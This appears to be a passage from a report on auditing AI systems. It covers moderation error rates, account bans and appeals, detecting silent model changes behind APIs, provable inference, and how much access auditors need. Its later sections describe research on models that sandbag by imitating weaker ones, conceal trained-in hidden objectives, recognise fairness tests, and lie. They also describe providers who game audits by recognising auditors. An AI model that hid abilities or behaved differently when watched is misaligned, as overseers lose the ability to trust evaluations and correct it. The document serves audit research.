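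Which error rate a company publishes also matters. In the first row of the table, the company could truthfully advertise that it leaves 99.95% of harmless requests alone, even though 99.8% of its alarms are false. Outsiders would need both figures to judge the system, preferably broken down by subject. Relative improvements, such as Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks, are less useful because nobody can convert them into a number of affected requests without knowing the starting rate.

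### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes figures on account bans every six months. The table draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and three editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, January 2026 and July 2026). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that cites Anthropic's page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
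|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and it overturned about 25 times as many bans. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. A single faulty detection rule, later corrected, could also have produced thousands of successful appeals.

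The number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate from these figures. If Anthropic corrected all its mistakes, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 0.4% of the total. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below 1.2 million, because an honest customer has much more reason to appeal a ban than someone who runs thousands of fake accounts. But some honest customers give up, and reviewers presumably reject some valid appeals.

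A breakdown of bans by reason would narrow the range of possible explanations. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated breaches of its usage policy, accounts created in unsupported locations and violations of its terms of service. A ban for an unsupported location is not evidence of how well the company detects dangerous requests. Anthropic already separates the child-abuse material it reports to the American authorities by method of detection, with 12,614 reports from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that finds new ones. It could publish similar detail about bans without describing its methods any further.

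Individual users may not learn much about why they were banned either. In the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, someone at an organisation that had lost access to Claude wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. "We can't know and can't avoid it," the poster wrote. The ban also covered the administrators' email addresses, so none of them could see the organisation's usage or bills, and Anthropic hadn't answered their messages. Outsiders can't check this story or tell how typical it is. But fertiliser matters to both farmers and bomb-makers, and an organisation that knew the topic had caused its ban could have explained why it was discussing it.

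### What companies could disclose safely

Developers have a good reason to keep their exact thresholds for reviewing accounts private. If a company announced that it reviewed any account with ten suspicious requests in a day, someone could open several accounts and send nine from each. Detailed explanations of individual refusals could also help people evade moderation.

Publishing overall figures carries much less risk. Someone trying to misuse a model gains almost nothing from learning that 11% of appeals succeed or that chemists get more false alarms than historians. A notice that another model has answered does not reveal where the threshold lies, but it does confirm that the request crossed it, a risk Anthropic now accepts for Fable 5. A company could also give fuller reasons to customers whose identity it has verified, or let an independent reviewer examine a sample of its decisions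 confidentially.

Both leading developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution. These rules help a user judge whether a model's refusal fits the company's stated aims. They are less useful for judging bans or refusals by a separate classifier.

AI developers vary widely in how much they voluntarily disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions score them on what they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and steps to reduce those risks. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down markedly from the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Stanford HAI says that all thirteen companies disclosed little or nothing about their models' effects on society.

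*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) ranked five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, in the middle. It suggests that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses do considerably better, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before signing a contract. The index covers much more than moderation, so a company's score doesn't show how well it explains refusals. A company could also score well on disclosure and still make poor moderation decisions.

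European law goes further for hosting services, which store material that users supply. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes their material or suspends their account because the material is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term involved, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The exceptions include deceptive commercial material posted in bulk, which would cover a lot of spam.

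The duty to give reasons doesn't extend to everything an AI company does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall within the act, and the overview doesn't list them. Features that let users store and share material seem the most likely to qualify. When a model refuses to answer, or the service passes a question to a weaker model, the company hasn't removed anything the user posted, so the duty probably doesn't apply. The report doesn't cover Anthropic's API. If Anthropic closed the account of a company that had built its product on Claude, that company might have to rely on its contract to get an explanation.

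## Unannounced changes to the model behind an API

An audit of a closed model describes how the model behaved during testing. The developer can change the model the next day without changing its name, and the audit may then no longer apply. Auditors who have downloaded a model's weights can repeat every test years later, but those who use an API can do so only if the provider still serves the same model.

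Providers have good reasons to change the models they serve. They may train a model further to correct a fault, or store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which makes it cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money: sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, cutting the amount of reasoning, shortening the text the model takes into account, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Customers don't see these changes, and they may not see when a provider reroutes a request for safety reasons. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, participants paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running. Without such proof, an auditor can't tell whether the public is using the model that outsiders evaluated.

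### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In the first half of 2023, many ChatGPT users became convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and found large changes in both directions. The June version of GPT-4 was less willing to answer sensitive questions and more often wrapped its code in extra text that kept it from running unedited. Most strikingly, GPT-4's performance collapsed on questions about whether a number was prime.

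In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the paper had measured behaviour, not capability. They explain that a model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it changes which of those capabilities the model displays in response to a given question. They also found that all 500 numbers tested in the first version of the paper were prime, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have got full marks.

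Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. In their view, neither version was doing the arithmetic. The March version would list the possible divisors and then give an answer without testing any of them.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance level. GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Much of the disagreement between the two teams probably comes from how they chose their non-primes. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a divisor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of the non-primes are even. The March version did well on the easy numbers because it could recognize, for example, that 16,450 ends in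 a zero.

The larger change was in how GPT-4 followed instructions. Chen and colleagues had asked it to reason step by step, but the June version skipped the reasoning and answered yes or no, so the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored only 59.6%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, since the June version may have stopped showing its reasoning without losing the ability to reason.

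But this distinction offers limited reassurance to someone relying on an audit. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would, because instructions that used to work stop working. Safety audits also often test behaviour. If an auditor reports that a model refuses a certain kind of question and fine-tuning later reverses this, the finding is out of date even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

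Anyone could compare the two versions because OpenAI had labelled them by date and offered both through its API. Frequent testing of a changing service gave less cause for concern. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and others daily. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, below 5% on some common benchmarks.

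Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and suspected that people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But Willison objected that OpenAI published no release notes, so developers were building on software that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that programmers learn to trust a certain behaviour, and when it changes without notice, the applications they built on it start to malfunction.

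### Comparing samples of answers

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes with statistics. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two different answers to one question prove nothing. The tester has to compare many answers and work out whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs no access to the inside of the model:

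1. Choose about 25 prompts. In one of their experiments, the model had to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the weights on the tester's own computer, and ten from the API at the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
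4. Find the average similarity of two reference answers (*A*), of two API answers (*B*), and of one answer from each source (*C*). The gap between the sources is *A* + *B* − 2*C*, which should be close to zero if both are running the same model.
5. Mix the two sets of answers together, divide them at random and calculate the gap again. Repeat this many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces.

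Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions, two API answers at 34%, and a reference answer and an API answer at 26%. The gap is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.12. If only one in 100 random divisions of the answers produces a gap that large, the tester has good evidence that the API is serving something different.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it typically detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark a text as machine-written) 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest kind of quantisation, which halves the storage for each weight. It nearly always detected the substitution of a different model, but only about three-quarters of the time when the two models were close relatives in Meta's Llama family.

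The test could also detect brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Training on computer code noticeably changed the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so an auditor can't assume that an update aimed at one subject hasn't changed the model's output on others.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had published. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision version. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed methods that would alter their answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, though according to the paper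 nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

A failed test doesn't show why the API's outputs differ from the original model's. The provider may have quantised the model to save money, or made a mistake in the code that picks each word. The answers also may not be worse. On a programming test, larger differences in output were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy.

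Closed models are harder to check because outsiders have no copy of the weights to compare against. An auditor can instead compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. If the auditor saved enough answers, this can show that the service has changed since the audit, but it can't show that the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

The official API can also serve as the reference for testing other sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. It combines the test with a fingerprinting method that tries to identify a model from its replies. At one of the three sellers tested with both methods, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed measurably from those of OpenAI's models. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't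 prove that a seller is honest, because the test covers only the answers they sampled.

That limitation matters for safety audits, because a change that affects only questions about viruses won't show up in continuations of Wikipedia articles. Occasional substitution is also hard to detect. If a provider swaps one answer in 20 for another model's, the gap in step 4 falls to 1/400 of what a complete swap would produce. The tester would then need roughly 400 times as many answers, or about 100,000 from each source instead of 250. If the test is run every day at a 1% significance level, a service that never changed would still fail three or four times a year. A provider that recognised the auditor's account could also serve it the original model while giving everyone else the cheaper one.

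### Proving which model answered

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving, without revealing the weights, that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

A zero-knowledge proof can show a customer that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing anything else about them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from one exact set of weights, and can't later find a different set that fits it. When the model answers a request, the provider's software generates a proof that the committed weights produced the answer. The customer's software checks the proof against the request, the answer and the fingerprint. It doesn't need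 the weights because it checks a mathematical encoding of the model's calculation instead of repeating the calculation. The encoding is built so that a false claim will almost certainly fail the check.

This would solve the auditor's problem of expiry, at least for the weights. The auditor could ask for proofs during the audit and publish the fingerprint with the results. Anyone who later received a proof with the same fingerprint would know that the answer came from the audited weights. Developers also have a reason to want these proofs, which could show that someone had tampered with their servers.

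The main obstacle is cost. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The table combines measurements from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GPU time, compared with running the model normally | about 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
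| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Time to prepare the commitment | about 39 minutes, which then covers about 16 million requests |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Hardware to generate proofs | one Nvidia H100 chip, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory |

The 1,024-token limit is roughly 750 English words, far too few for a long document or for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The speed of about 110 tokens a second also depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes, while a single request takes about a minute. Still, the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate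 progress".

A provider would need to prove only a sample of its answers. Proving one in 1,000, chosen by outsiders after the answers had gone out, would add about 7 to 9% to GPU time. Spot checks would also catch occasional substitutions that statistical tests miss. If a provider swapped one answer in 20, checking proofs for 100 random answers would expose it more than 99% of the time, because it couldn't produce valid proofs for the swapped ones. This only works if the provider can't predict which answers outsiders will choose.

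The software has gaps too. Anthropic's team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A slow reference checker written in Lean agreed with the fast everyday checker on every test proof. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally checked. A mistake in it couldn't make a correct checker accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

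Song, an independent researcher, objects that FlashProve proves a version of the calculation that uses whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals for speed. The results can diverge over a long answer, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest provider might then be unable to prove that its model wrote the answer.

Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the calculation the service ran and allows for rounding. It also commits the provider to its hidden instructions, which can change a model's behaviour without any change to the weights. But its guarantee is looser, because at the default settings a provider could replace just under half the words of every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much work. Song has generated a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights in about seven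 and a half minutes of GPU time, so it's unclear how well the method would work on the largest commercial models.

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several checks that need less computation work only if the checker has the model's weights. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed for verification by using techniques designed to keep data private. They focus on outside companies that host models and might run a weaker one than the customer paid for.

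Even a perfect proof would establish only where an answer came from, so a biased or dangerous model can generate valid proofs as easily as a good one. A proof about the weights doesn't cover the classifiers that screened the request, and when a classifier blocks a request before the model writes anything, there is no answer to prove. Song's first version also leaves out external classifiers, although a provider could commit to them separately.

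Anthropic at first hid the limits in Claude Fable 5. A proof might have exposed two of the three methods behind them, steering vectors and fine-tuning. Both would have changed the calculation, so the answers would no longer have matched a commitment to the ordinary model. A customer might have missed the third method, altering the prompt, if the proof allowed the provider to add hidden instructions.

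### Dated versions and notice of retirement

A provider can prevent much of the confusion more easily by giving each version of a model a dated name and leaving that version unchanged. Researchers can use the dated name, and customers who want the latest version can use a general name that the provider redirects from time to time. This relies on the provider keeping its word, but outsiders can use the statistical test to check whether a dated version's answers still match its earlier ones.

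Dated versions don't last, however. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early code-writing model unrelated to its current product of the same name. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out at the time that nobody would be able to reproduce the results of about a hundred research papers that had relied on Codex. After researchers complained, OpenAI said it would keep the model available to them through its research access programme. Some of the work could then still be reproduced, but researchers needed OpenAI's approval to check findings about its own model.

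Four months later, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that OpenAI was keeping its dated versions available for only a few months. Developers now tend to give more warning. OpenAI publishes a list of models due for retirement, with dates and suggested replacements. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Two months is a reasonable time for a business to test a replacement, but peer review often takes longer, so a model may be retired before an audit of it is published.

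In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes it possible to repeat an old audit, though the pledge doesn't give outsiders the right to do so. A developer could go further by keeping retired models running for approved researchers, who would send far fewer requests than the public and could tolerate slow responses.

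Auditors can record the exact version, date and settings, and save enough answers to compare with later ones. They also need to know when the safeguards change, which can happen while the dated model name stays the same. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 without renaming the model, so anyone who had measured in July how often it answered biology questions would have had to repeat the measurement.

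## How much access an audit needs

Even if a model never changed, auditors couldn't run every test they want through an ordinary API account. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit takes more than sending a model questions and reading its answers. Some companies have lobbied for the opposite view. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

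### The limits of asking questions

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They may miss a jailbreak or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears). Auditors can therefore find faults by querying a model, but can't prove it has none, however many queries they run.

An API also hides which part of a system produced a result, such as whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter blocked it. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights, because the thief wouldn't have to run the filter.

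The auditor's choice of questions can mislead too. Casper and colleagues point out that a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer that knows the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

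Queries also reveal little about how to repair a fault. A developer can train the model on the examples it failed on, but this may hide the fault without removing its cause. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training on harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

Auditors who have a model's weights have better tools than those who can only query it. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can fine-tune the model to find out whether it still has dangerous abilities that it refuses to use. They can also study its internal activations. For example, an auditor limited to queries can test whether a model panders to users' politics only by looking for examples of it. If an auditor with the weights found nothing in the activations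 that distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model wasn't pandering.

Some problems are easier to find in materials outside the model, such as its training data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. A developer's test results can also help auditors focus on what the developer didn't test.

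Like Shevlane, Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could run an auditor's analysis on their own computers, to keep model weights and trade secrets from leaking. Auditors could also work in a secure room on site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed a secure API that is flexible enough for such analysis. Some internal values look harmless but would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

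Their paper shows what deeper access makes possible, but it doesn't measure how much better real audits become. Apollo Research (2024), an evaluation organisation that helped write it, says the aim is to establish both that a system behaves in a certain way and why, but not every audit has to explain why.

### What researchers said they needed

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 researchers and reviewed 66 papers on AI safety. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that the access they could get often determined which projects they pursued. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied only models that the company had built. Academic researchers had that kind of access for only one of their 18 papers.

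Eight interviewees said that APIs came with too little information about the models behind them. In one case, a researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had had no such training, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations.

The interviews also partly supported developers. Researchers who evaluate models said they could still do plenty of useful work with prompts and answers alone, and five of the six papers that used only an API were evaluations. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, wanted almost complete access, but one interviewee was fairly confident that no interpretability method was yet good enough to settle questions about safety.

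In 2023, interviewees complained that the best downloadable models were too weak to show the abilities they wanted to study. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months, so researchers can study many of those abilities in a model they have downloaded. They still can't assume that a particular closed model works the same way.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a separate research API. It would give researchers information about a model's size and training, show the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and keep old versions available. Researchers could also fine-tune models and compare related ones of different sizes. Only the most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive features.

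### Measuring bias through an API

Outsiders can measure many kinds of bias without seeing inside a model, because discrimination shows up in its decisions. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of two groups that get a favourable decision:

gap = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2)

If a model recommends interviews for 32% of men and 29% of women, the gap doesn't by itself prove unfair treatment, since the men and women who applied may have had different experience. Auditors often control for this by sending pairs of applications that are identical except for the name.

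In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models through commercial APIs. They took about 6,000 real job adverts and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. One candidate in each pair had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for the comparison by race, and all but one also judged 48,048 pairs for a comparison by gender.

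The table shows five of the models. Positive numbers favour White or male names, in percentage points.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear difference) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear difference) | +0.11 (no clear difference) |

In a large field experiment at 108 American companies, human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured them slightly more. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for a small Llama model. The researchers suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias, but they tested only one model from before the change.

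An auditor planning such a test has to decide how many questions to ask. If both groups get a "yes" about 30% of the time, and the auditor wants to measure the gap to within 2 points with 95% confidence, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,000

An auditor who wanted to compare eight combinations of race and gender to within 2 points would need about 4,000 queries for each combination, or 32,000 in total. Small audit teams may notice the cost of that many queries. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number for each combination to about 16,000.

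An audit needs considerably fewer applications if they come in matched pairs, because most differences between applications cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in only 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 550 pairs would measure the gap to within 2 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan used 24,024 pairs and measured it to within about 0.3 percentage points.

### What these bias audits miss

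A precise measurement can still depend on how the auditor asked the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes conflicting results from earlier audits that used names to test for bias. One reported that Black women received the worst advice across 42 prompt templates, and another, with 750,000 prompts, that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women. Names are also a limited test, since other work found that models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

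The rest of the text also affects the results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job adverts. Inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit disadvantaged them. An audit that used only one style of advert could miss either effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. Listing a candidate first raised their rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

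In Vohra and Ravikiran's simplest kind of test, the models ranked four applicants who were identical except for their names, and always ranked them as ties. When shown such a request and asked what it was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties couldn't reveal a preference, but they don't prove the models were hiding one, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby. When the applicants differed in quality as well as name, the models volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time, so the researchers relied on those rankings instead.

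Even a well-designed audit of a model doesn't cover the products built on it. A recruitment service may add its own instructions, reject some applicants before the model sees them, or interview only those above a certain score. A recruiter may then ignore the result. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to almost all of the 500 largest American companies, must face class-action discrimination claims. Testing such a claim would require access to the product or records of what happened to real applicants.

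Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree that a model can behave very differently in different applications, and argue that this is a reason to inspect its internals. Inspection could reveal a dangerous ability that a particular application doesn't use. But it couldn't show an auditor how an employer uses a score, so a bias audit may need the employer's records more than the model's weights.

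### Trading access for data and computing

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps compared with more queries or more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, the number of queries it got and the probe's size, and ran each combination 64 times.

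The researchers first gave access to the model's final output, then to the numerical scores behind it and to the hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output. They revealed these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the demographic parity gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
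| Detecting falsified responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to internals |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | The first hidden layer revealed |

In the fairness task, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. Enlarging the probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while more access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. The parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

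The second task tested whether an auditor could catch a developer giving false answers. For each false answer, the researchers replaced the model's response to the auditor's input with its response to a different one. They chose the input most similar to the auditor's that produced the opposite decision.

The probe's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than chance. With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Adding the score behind each decision raised it by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because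 it retained more detail about the input, which made the mismatch with the auditor's question easier to detect. With all of this access, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, so an auditor using the probe would make many mistakes.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which the four language models either answered true-or-false questions honestly or lied as instructed. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The table gives the probe's average AUROC.

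| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With access to one hidden layer, the probe did slightly better on 100 transcripts than it did on 3,000 without access to any hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, so a developer could give auditors most of the benefit without exposing the whole model. But results varied by model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and deeper layers continued to help only on Mistral.

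The probes were much worse at detecting new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. When the lie consisted of choosing a different answer from the model's usual one, two models' probes scored slightly below 0.50. Extra data often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor therefore can't rely on the 0.99 score when looking for kinds of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

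The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny networks with five inputs, trained on synthetic data. The results show what can happen in principle, but a regulator can't use them to work out how many queries or layers an audit of Claude or ChatGPT would need. The paper's charts also show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, picked by test score, so an auditor with one attempt would probably do worse.

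Arguments about access in general are hard to settle because the access an auditor needs depends on the task. An auditor who wants to measure a parity gap could accept more queries instead of internal access, but extra queries would be a poor substitute for an auditor who suspects that the developer is falsifying simple yes-or-no answers.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

A safety auditor may not know what to look for. Anthropic researchers studied this problem in a 2025 auditing game, in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not. This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument best, but it comes from a single model and doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data.

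In a larger experiment, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined or altered activations were less successful than this tool, and one meant to push the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

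This is evidence that more access does not always produce a better audit. But the best black-box tools relied on techniques that a closed chat service may not allow, such as skipping the chat format or writing the beginning of the model's reply. The agent also made poor use of some evidence that other tools had found, so a skilled human might benefit more from internal access. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent's results worse.

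Auditors may also have to find out whether a model is sandbagging, or hiding what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team had 160 hours of work in which to find those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three ordinary models as sandbaggers.

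The black-box methods failed because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Analysis of the activations pointed to one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single worked example of a test question restored its full performance. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly.

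For a safety audit, restoring a hidden ability may matter more than proving that the model hid it. Fine-tuning a model gives an auditor a better estimate of what it could do if misused, even if the auditor doesn't know why its earlier scores were low. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might work less well on a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons, because theirs had only learned to perform badly unless given a password.

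### When the provider recognises the auditor

All audits by query assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking that an API runs the promised model, states that the provider must be unable to tell the auditor from an ordinary user. A provider might recognise the auditor's account. It might also recognise the unusual questions that some tests use, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out.

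Cheating on a bias audit can take very little effort. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum number of answers a provider must change:

changes needed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose an audit has 200 queries from each of two groups, and the gap between their rates is 1 percentage point over the limit. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a point, so the provider can pass by changing two of the 400 answers.

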